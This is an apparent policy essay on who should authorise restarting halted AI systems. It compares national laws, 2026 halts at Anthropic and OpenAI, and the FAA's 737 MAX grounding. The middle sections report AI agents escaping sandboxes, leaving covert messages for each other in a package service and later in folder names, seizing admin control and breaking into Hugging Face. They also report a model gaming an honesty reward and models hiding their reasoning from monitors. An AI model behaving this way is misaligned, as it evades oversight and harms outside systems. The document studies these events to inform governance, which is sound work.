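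Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model such as Fable 5. The article calls this a request, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The clause granting this power has no time limit and no condition like the one in Article 82.

Article 26 of the act also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and to inform the provider and the authority. A hospital that did so would apparently decide for itself when to switch the system back on.

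Under Korea's 2020 emergency shutdown provision, the head of any central government agency may request a shutdown to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This suggests that the halt loses its justification once harm is no longer imminent, but the provision does not specify who decides that. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government could meet a real emergency. Sharing the power would also cause trouble at the restart, because one agency might consider the danger over while another was ready to request a new shutdown. A newer Korean act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to "cease or correct" a violation after an investigation. This implies that the halt ends when the company corrects the violation, but the act sets out no procedure for confirming the correction.

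Perez judges Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, to be the most complete of the national instruments in assigning responsibility for stopping AI systems. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require "temporary suspension, recall, or reassessment". The article lists these measures as alternatives, so an agency could apparently suspend a system without reassessing it, or let it return before the reassessment is finished. This reading is tentative because it depends on the word "or" in an unofficial English translation. Even if reassessment is required before a restart, the article does not say who would carry it out or what standard the system must meet.

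China's 2023 measures on generative AI are unusual in requiring a repair as well as a halt. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem, for instance by training the model further, and then report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses. The measures are meant to control information, and a regulator can check fairly directly whether a chatbot still produces a banned text, but it would be much harder to check whether a model has stopped concealing things from its monitors.

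### Two Californian bills that failed

S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", to describe in advance the conditions for one, and to take into account that it might disrupt critical infrastructure. In Perez's account, these provisions do not require developers to describe the conditions for restarting.

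The bill handled near-copies better. A full shutdown would have covered the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, so a developer could not have halted a model and carried on with a modified version. The US House of Representatives bill has no such language, so a company under an order could dispute whether a retrained version was still the system that the Secretary had halted.

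The clearest rule for ending a halt comes from California's PAUSE Act, a bill about companion chatbots that also failed to become law. It specified both who could end the halt and what evidence they had to review. If a user expressed a credible crisis for a second time within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the user's messages in context and decided what to do next. Perez points out that the moderator would have been an employee or agent of the operator, so the decision would have stayed inside the company. Such a rule is easier to write for one conversation, which a moderator can read in full, than for a whole model.

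### Proposals since September 2026

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it unclear who would trigger the kill switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off, and when using them would be justified. These questions, like most of the recent proposals, are about stopping AI systems rather than restarting them.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent on 16 September. It would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said that the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. A company that decides when to press the switch would presumably also decide when to restart the model. Senator Rand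 Paul, also a Republican, blocked the bill. He warned that such a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Kennedy as seeing "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sets a condition for ending a halt. According to Sanders's office, it would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is up and running. The pause would apply to a whole field of development, and ending it would require no evidence that any particular system is safe. Tying the pause to the regulator's readiness makes some sense, because a pause with no competent body to end it would probably end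 through political pressure. But the new regulator would then have to make the hard decisions about individual systems.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, recommends internal controls and outside audits. Perez notes that it has no provision on halting a system, and therefore none on restarting one. According to Perez, Britain had no binding AI statute as of July, and so no AI-specific law for ordering or ending a halt.

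In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to legislate on AI before the midterm elections. Democratic senator Mark Warner attributed the inaction to habit: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). If Warner is right, Congress may write its first restart rule while a system is halted and its owner is asking to restart it.

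## The view that the developer should decide

Where no law determines who decides when to restart a halted AI system, the company that built it does. Anthropic and OpenAI both halted and restarted parts of their work several times in 2026, which provides some evidence of how well this arrangement works.

### What the developer knows and can test

The company that trained a halted model holds most of the evidence about it. Before its February rollback of Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic noticed that the model kept addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the model learned this behaviour. It then changed the training environments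 (the practice tasks and their scoring rules) and resumed training. To make the same decisions, a regulator would have needed the logs, the checkpoints and the environments, as well as someone able to recognise an odd code comment as a warning.

A developer can also test its own explanation of a fault. In July, Anthropic reported break-ins by its models, and it suspected that flawed training environments had contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the reported break-ins. Few outsiders could have run the experiment, because it required real training environments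 and the means to retrain a large model.

A developer that restarts too early also bears some of the consequences. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, 15 states told the company to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. But liability deters a company only if somebody can trace the harm to it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents a week later.

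A company may also be more willing to stop a system if it can decide when to restart it. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. The next day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had told the administration voluntarily. If OpenAI had needed an official's permission to resume, it might have waited for firmer evidence before stopping. This is a guess, since nobody has seen how these companies behave under a different rule.

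### OpenAI's restart of 7 July

The best-documented case of a developer restarting its own system, described in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, went badly. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. Since May, agents had been using it to leave each other messages, and some had reached the internet through it.

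On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control, so they took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Staff rebuilt it, removed a shared password and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators.

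Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

The case for restarting was that staff had closed the known route. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but the agents then found another flaw. The repair also did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible for the break-in during the weeks when agents had the message board. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the model's agents made a new one by writing messages into folder names.

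OpenAI had the information it needed, since a team inside the company had seen the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize the significance of this. The argument that the developer should decide because it knows more depends on what one team knows reaching the people who approve the restart.

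Defenders of developer control can answer, probably correctly, that this was a failure of internal communication and that no agency would have known more on 7 July. Still, an outside authority would presumably have asked for a written account of the cause, and compiling it might have revealed the May observations. OpenAI could also require such an account from its own staff.

Representative Greg Casar complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had allowed evaluations to continue after both alerts. Casar (2026) is right about the first alert. After the second, evaluations stopped for about two days, apparently because of the loss of Artifactory and not because anyone decided to halt the agents. That may be why the restart looked like a routine repair. OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart.

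### OpenAI's later halts

OpenAI was more cautious after a new alert on 19 July. Responders began stopping ExploitGym the same day, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which staff had found after reporting that the whole family had been shut down. OpenAI has locked away the weights and has not reported bringing the model back.

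According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for the rest of its research the company paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then judged each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

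That run was still on hold on 26 August and restarted two days later. OpenAI announced the restart on 1 September and said that new safety and security requirements were in place. It gave no results from the smaller runs, so the public can't tell whether they produced the kind of evidence the company wanted.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which agents could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The test is relevant because it measures the behaviour that caused the July break-in, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided what result was good enough.

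### Anthropic's freeze and summer pauses

Anthropic came closer to using written restart criteria in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

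During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and allowed each one back into training only after it had been fixed and recertified. Anthropic set the standard, certified the repairs and authorised the return. It later found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites the chain-of-thought errors as evidence that the company's development processes are not reliable enough for the rate of progress it expects.

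After the July incidents, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It resumed its own tests after adding a classifier that blocks escape attempts, searching past transcripts for escapes and strengthening its sandboxes. Outside testers could resume after agreeing to new practices, such as checking the sandbox before every evaluation. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some environments remained off pending manual review, and others pending a better classifier.

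### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic's safety policy used to imply a condition for restarting a halted model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. If Anthropic had halted a model for lack of safeguards, it could have restarted the model once they were in place.

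Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It justifies the change in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has made some commitments that apply only if competitors do the same. Anthropic (2026) adds in its log of policy changes that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

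The rewrite removed the implied restart condition along with the duty to stop, because a company free to pause for any reason is also free to resume for any reason. The competitive argument is strongest for long or open-ended pauses and weaker for a few weeks spent repairing a known fault. Anthropic itself spent several weeks on its riskier environments that summer.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 still has a condition of this kind. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development as well as before release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision. For a halted Critical model, the group would in effect be the certifier and the leadership the restart authority. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety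 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The company wants broader safeguards, and the new version may well be stricter, but restart criteria do little to constrain a company that can rewrite them while a model is halted.

In August OpenAI also promised clearer internal rules on who can "stop a run or approve restarting it", but did not name anyone. Soon afterwards it told two House Democrats, Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar dates the letter to 31 August, while The Next Web (2026) gives 2 September. If software decides when to halt a system, the first person to judge the danger may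 be whoever decides whether to restart it.

### Judging its own case

A developer that decides on its own restart has a conflict of interest, because the halt costs it money. OpenAI acknowledged that its pauses had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a single announcement on 1 September, it rated Astra as Critical and judged its own safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on the most advanced hacking abilities. It called Astra its most aligned model to date. Eight days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing and made Astra harder to audit than earlier models. Blumenthal (2026) also described Astra as more prone to deception.

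Defenders of developer control can point to outside evaluators. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total and that the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had real access, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evaluations resumed on 7 July, so most of the researchers' work concerned what the agents did after the restart, not whether OpenAI should have allowed it.

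Evaluators also need to see the repaired system. After OpenAI fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5 in the spring, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so outsiders had only the company's word that the fix worked. Anthropic plans an independent review by METR of its own July incidents, but it restarted most of the affected work first. In September, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Perez notes that Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement and that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators could examine a repair before the restart and leave the decision to the company.

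On present evidence, board committees are a weaker check. OpenAI says its remedial work went through its normal safety governance, which includes the advisory group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It does not say whether either body could have blocked a restart. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a role in choosing the board, can request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This gives the trustees some control over the evidence but not over the restart itself.

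Companies can also publish their reasons, and both have been fairly open about their mistakes. But they usually publish after the restart.

| Halted work | Halt | Restart | Halt made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview training | February | Date not given | 31 August |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | April | About a month later | 31 August |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity evaluations | 5 July | 7 July | By 26 August |
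| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | After the July break-in | Two weeks later | 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest training run | After the July break-in | 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests and riskier environments | After its July incidents | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | In stages | 7 August |

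In five of the seven cases, the public learned of the halt only after all or most of the work had restarted. Some delay is reasonable. On 6 July, for instance, OpenAI had just told Artifactory's maker about an unpatched flaw, and announcing it would have helped attackers. That risk does not explain why a training rollback went undisclosed for six months.

The published accounts are also selective. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) complains that neither company had released the logs Casar had asked for. He says the questions OpenAI left unanswered include how it had classified the models under its own framework and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether the restart of 7 July broke OpenAI's own rules.

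On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. Under such a duty, the government might have learned of the forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the July restart, if the staff who saw it had recognised that it should be reported.

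## The view that the agency that ordered the halt should lift it

Export-control law happened to give Commerce Secretary Lutnick the power both to halt Fable 5 and to release it, but there are good reasons to give one public agency both powers deliberately.

The main argument for this view is accountability. If the agency that ordered a halt also decides when to lift it, the public knows whom to blame if a dangerous system is restarted, whereas two separate offices could blame each other. Unlike a developer, the agency also loses no revenue while the system is off.

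The agency also knows why it ordered the halt. Its staff saw the first evidence, argued with the developer about it and followed the investigation. A separate restart authority would have to learn all this from files. It might check only that the developer had repaired the fault named in the order, even if the agency had broader concerns.

Deadlock is also less likely when one agency can both order and lift a halt. Several agencies had views on Fable 5's return, but one letter from Lutnick was enough to end the halt. If two bodies had shared the power, the model might have stayed off only because they could not agree. A single agency can also make the conditions for running a system take effect as soon as the halt ends, so the system cannot return unexamined.

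The arrangement's effect on the agency's own behaviour is harder to predict. An official who can later lift a halt may be more willing to order one, but may then delay lifting it because doing so looks like admitting a mistake.

The best-documented test of this view is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the grounding on 13 March 2019 and lifted it on 18 November 2020.

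### The fault in the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the FAA's (2020) review, this made the control column feel lighter in a few unusual manoeuvres than the regulations allow. One is the approach to a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the aircraft is flying too slowly or too steeply.

Boeing dealt with this by adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. That pushed the nose down and made the column feel heavier.

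The aircraft has two sensors that measure this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could counter it with an electric switch, but MCAS pushed again five seconds after they released the switch. Each push moved the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees further. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer raise the nose by pulling on the column. An alert meant to warn them that the two sensors' readings differed worked only if their airline had chosen an optional indicator.

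Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA did not ground the model. Nine days after the crash, it ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to work on the software. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same.

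Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Over the next three days, the FAA received satellite tracking data that resembled the Lion Air flight's, and investigators found wreckage showing that MCAS could have been active. The agency then grounded the aircraft. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the notice that later ended the grounding, describes the evidence the agency had in March 2019 as indicating only "the possibility of a shared cause".

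### What the FAA required before the return

Boeing's new software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing chose a figure large enough to allow for normal differences between working sensors but small enough to detect a broken one. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle rises too high, and it stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.

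The FAA first reviewed MCAS and then the whole system that moves the stabiliser, where it found two dangers that had played no known part in the crashes. A rare fault inside a flight computer could also move the stabiliser and leave the pilots little time to react, so Boeing added a monitor that makes the two computers check each other. Some of the stabiliser's wires ran closer together than the rules allow, and damage to a single bundle could have moved the stabiliser, so airlines had to separate the wires.

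In March 2019 an FAA board tried an early version of the new software in a simulator and provisionally decided that pilots needed only ground training. Boeing then revised the software several times. In September 2020 a joint board of American, Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities concluded that pilots also needed simulator sessions, including practice with a runaway stabiliser and with a false sensor reading at take-off. If the FAA had released the aircraft with the early software, pilots might have flown it without that practice.

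Four airline crews tested the new design in a simulator. Each flew at least four of seven failure scenarios, such as a sensor that was off by 40 degrees or one that broke off during take-off, and nobody told them what to do. Boeing chose the scenarios because they were hard to detect and manage, and the FAA accepted its choice.

The FAA says it did more than 60,000 hours of work. In that time, its staff spent about 50 hours on flight and simulator tests and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of testing by Boeing. The agency therefore relied on about 80 hours of Boeing's testing for each hour of its own.

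The FAA also set up a Technical Advisory Board to check both its own work and Boeing's. The members were FAA specialists who had not worked on the original approval, along with experts from the Air Force, NASA and a government transport research centre. They listed eleven items to settle before the plane returned to service. One was a possible failure of a flight computer's processor and memory, found during certification tests in the simulator. The board accepted the solutions to all eleven, but it only advised the FAA, which kept the authority to decide.

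In August 2020 the agency published its proposed conditions and invited public comment. On 17 November it approved the new design. The next day it issued the final conditions as an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe type of aircraft. Administrator Steve Dickson signed the order ending the grounding the same day.

The FAA timed these documents so that, for aircraft already on the US register, the grounding ended only when the directive was published and took effect. The directive then barred each aircraft from flying until its owner had made the required changes. Ending the grounding therefore did not put any of these aircraft back in the air, as the agency stressed at the time, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020).

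The owner of each aircraft had to install the software, reroute the wires, test both sensors and make a check flight. The FAA separately approved every US airline's training programme. According to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the FAA also kept for itself the job of certifying aircraft that Boeing had built since the grounding, and planned to inspect each one in person. Airlines were responsible for the work on aircraft already delivered.

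Passenger flights resumed gradually, starting with the Brazilian airline Gol on 9 December 2020. Fortune (2020) reports that American Airlines planned just one round trip a day, between Miami and New York, until 4 January, while United intended to wait until February and Southwest until March. The return was gradual because each aircraft needed work and the airlines were cautious, not because the FAA had ordered it to be staged.

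Over these two years the FAA kept the authority to decide but demanded more evidence. It grounded the aircraft because of a possible link between two crashes, and let it fly again only after identifying the common cause and approving a redesign. It also raised its standard for the repair. In November 2018 it had accepted a remedy that depended on pilots reacting correctly, but by 2020 it required that no foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system should make a safe landing depend on how quickly pilots reacted. A rule can therefore make restarting harder than halting while leaving both decisions to the same body.

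The FAA lifted the order before Ethiopian investigators had published their final report, so it worked from their preliminary and interim findings.

### The agency that approved the aircraft

The FAA had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to make some findings on its behalf. When the FAA reviewed the repair, it was therefore also reviewing its own mistake.

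The most thorough criticism of the original approval came from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA itself had set up. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired the panel, and its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that they knew too little about MCAS. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees acting for the FAA. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the panel concluded that the agency was not involved enough to properly judge how Boeing proposed to certify MCAS.

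However, the panel, quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, thought that delegating a lot of work need not compromise safety if the FAA stayed adequately engaged. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* adds that the members did not have to agree on every conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how many supported each one.

Boeing had assumed in its safety assessments of the original design that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unexpected movement of the controls. US accident investigators criticised this assumption, and in September 2019 they asked the FAA to make Boeing consider how pilots would respond with several alarms going off at once, as had happened in both crashes.

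An agency in this position has a reason to define the fault narrowly. A patch is enough to fix one piece of software, but if the problem is how the agency approves aircraft, other aircraft may have similar faults. The FAA mostly avoided defining the fault too narrowly. It widened its review beyond MCAS, delegated none of the compliance findings on the redesign to Boeing, and brought in outsiders. But Boeing still produced the data and ran most of the tests. Flying reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader remained critical of the review and of what they saw as the agency's close ties with Boeing.

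The FAA was also under unusual scrutiny. The crashes had killed 346 people, several official inquiries were under way, and foreign regulators were checking its work. An agency that had misjudged an obscure AI system might face none of this, and could then find it easy to approve a narrow repair.

US officials may also have been reviewing their own earlier judgement in June, if the government had indeed approved Fable 5 before its launch.

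### Regulators abroad

The FAA's decision applied only to the United States. Under international aviation rules, each country decides whether aircraft on its own register may fly. This was the most effective check on the FAA, because regulators in Europe, Canada and China had ordered their own halts and did not have to lift them when the FAA did.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grounded the 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. Within days, it set four conditions for the aircraft's return, the first of which was a sufficient understanding of both crashes, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. The agency therefore set its restart criteria before anyone had a repair to defend. EASA (2020) published its proposed directive for comment on 24 November 2020, after about 20 of its experts had worked on the case for about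 20 months.

EASA had also approved the aircraft in 2017. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical. EASA had concentrated on the features that others had highlighted, such as the engines and the cockpit displays. A second regulator adds little protection if it examines only what the first regulator and the manufacturer bring to its attention.

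EASA ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions for the return to service, and reviewed the whole flight control system. When its pilots flew some combined failures in the simulator, the results differed from what Boeing had documented as expected. EASA did not consider the differences unsafe, but it made Boeing agree to improve how it analyses such failures. It also concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS were not isolated.

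Boeing had not suitably tested how a faulty sensor would affect certain approaches that require very precise navigation. EASA ran its own simulator tests, found that the results did not fully meet its standard, and banned the 737 MAX from flying those approaches. It also raised the minimum height for using the autopilot because it decided that pilots might need a full second to notice a fault, rather than the half second Boeing had assumed.

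EASA lifted its ban on 27 January 2021. It left some improvements for later because it did not consider them necessary for immediate safety. For example, Boeing had to complete a study of the cockpit alerts within twelve months. It also had to develop a more reliable source of angle data for the next version of the aircraft, then fit it to the existing fleet.

Canada kept its ban when the FAA lifted the American one. Transport Canada (2020) approved the design changes on 17 December 2020 but would not let the aircraft fly commercially until training and maintenance plans were in place. It issued its own directive on 18 January 2021 and ended the ban two days later. According to Transport Canada's *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements* (2021), the department's experts had spent well over 15,000 hours on the review and influenced many of the FAA's decisions.

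Canada and EASA differed from the FAA over the stick shaker, a loud device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A faulty sensor can set it off for an entire flight. The Canadians and Europeans let pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker, and Canada required coloured caps so that pilots could find the right one. The FAA thought pulling a breaker in flight was riskier than putting up with the noise. The FAA notes that Boeing gave all the regulators identical data, so regulators can apparently disagree about a repair even when they have the same evidence. Transport Canada added that its extra requirements did not mean the American version was unsafe.

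China was the first country to ground the aircraft and took much longer than the others to release it. On the day the FAA lifted its order, the Chinese regulator restated three conditions: an approved design, fully trained pilots and a clear result from the crash investigations (Global Times' *China sticks to own rules regarding Boeing 737 Max back to service* (2020)). It issued its directive on 2 December 2021. The directive required the same changes as the FAA's, according to Aviation Today's *China Issues Airworthiness Directive for Boeing 737 MAX System and Manual Changes* (2021), but did not end the ban. An official quoted in Lee's *Boeing 737 MAX to return to China's skies* expected domestic flights to resume by the beginning of 2022 at the latest, but they did not resume until 13 January 2023.

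| Regulator | Halt | Return | Main differences from the FAA's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FAA) | 13 March 2019 | Order lifted 18 November 2020 | – |
| Canada | March 2019 | Ban lifted 20 January 2021 | Option to silence the stick shaker; coloured caps; extra training |
| European Union (EASA) | 12 March 2019 | Ban lifted 27 January 2021 | Option to silence the stick shaker; some precision approaches banned; higher minimum height for the autopilot; later improvements agreed |
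| China | March 2019 | Directive 2 December 2021; first domestic passenger flight 13 January 2023 | Same changes to the aircraft; clear result from the crash investigations |

Modifying aircraft and retraining pilots would have taken some of the thirteen months between China's directive and the first domestic flight, and the pandemic had reduced demand for travel. But other interests may have played a part. Lee notes that the 737 MAX was important to a trade deal between China and the United States. According to Freed's timeline, the Chinese regulator certified a domestic competitor, the C919, in September 2022. A month later, China Southern scheduled 737 MAX flights and then cancelled them. This doesn't prove that the delay was political, but a regulator that can keep a halt in force indefinitely can also use it for purposes other than safety.

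On the whole, the foreign decisions support giving one agency the power both to order a halt and to lift it. Each regulator ended its own halt, and EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) expressly replaces the safety directive the agency had issued on 12 March 2019. Foreign agencies with the same two powers acted as a check on the FAA, and this worked without dividing responsibility inside the United States. The FAA knew that its reasoning would have to persuade them, and it published its review partly to help them decide.

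### Two faster returns

Two other Boeing aircraft returned much sooner under the same authority. The FAA grounded the 787 on 16 January 2013 after two of its lithium-ion batteries had overheated, and airlines resumed flying it in late April. Investigators did not yet know why the batteries had failed, but the FAA accepted a redesign that made a failure less likely and added a steel box to contain any failure and vent the smoke outside the aircraft.

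On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA responded with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), which grounded the affected aircraft and set the condition for their return, an inspection by a method the agency approved. The FAA approved the method on 24 January, and the first aircraft were carrying passengers again two days later.

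The length of these halts depended mostly on what the agency had to establish. Mechanics can check for missing bolts by opening a panel, and engineers can test a steel battery box by setting fire to a battery inside it. The 737 MAX halt lasted twenty months because the fault involved software, sensors and human reactions, and because the search for it kept revealing other faults. A fixed end date would have suited Boeing, which was pressing for an early return, but it might well have come before the agency found the computer fault or decided on simulator training.

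### What carries over to AI

An AI agency could copy much of the FAA's procedure. It could halt a system on suspicion, then require a tested explanation and a repair before lifting the halt. It could also examine more than the part that failed. After the jailbreak in June, for example, a review on the FAA's model would have tested the new classifier and also examined the other safeguards and whatever they were blocking.

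An agency could easily copy the way the FAA ended its order, by keeping a halt in force until a second binding order setting the conditions for running the system took effect. Lutnick set his terms for Fable 5 in a private letter, but the FAA published its conditions in draft and then in final form, so airlines, pilots and foreign regulators could object to them and later check whether anyone had broken them.

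When the FAA issues an emergency order, US aviation law also requires it to begin a formal proceeding about the emergency immediately and, when practicable, to give that proceeding priority over other work. The AI Kill Switch Act sets deadlines for appeals but imposes no such duty. A similar duty would not guarantee a quick decision, since the FAA took twenty months to let the 737 MAX fly again, but it would give a developer with a finished repair a proceeding in which to present it.

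The largest difference is that an aircraft returns to a licensing regime and an AI system does not. Before the crashes, the FAA had approved the 737 MAX's design by issuing a type certificate. To return the plane to service, Boeing had to show that the changed parts met dozens of numbered rules on matters such as stall behaviour, wiring and cockpit alerts. No US agency issues a similar certificate for frontier models. Perez points out that, in his executive order of June 2026, President Trump expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

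If AI developers don't need a licence, the agency has to invent a standard for restarting models during the emergency. It can ask whether the developer has removed the danger named in the order, but it has no agreed list of other safety requirements. The burden of proof may also fall on the agency. An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design complies, because nobody may fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft. But an AI developer was free to offer its model before the halt, so a court might expect the agency to show that the danger still exists. That could be difficult if the developer holds most of the evidence.

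A licensing regime also gives the agency influence after the restart. EASA could leave some improvements for later because Boeing needed its approval for the next version, the 737-10. An AI developer can usually release a successor without approval. An agency that expects no later chance to make demands may ask for everything it wants before the first restart, including things that have little to do with the fault. Anthropic's promises about future models may be an example.

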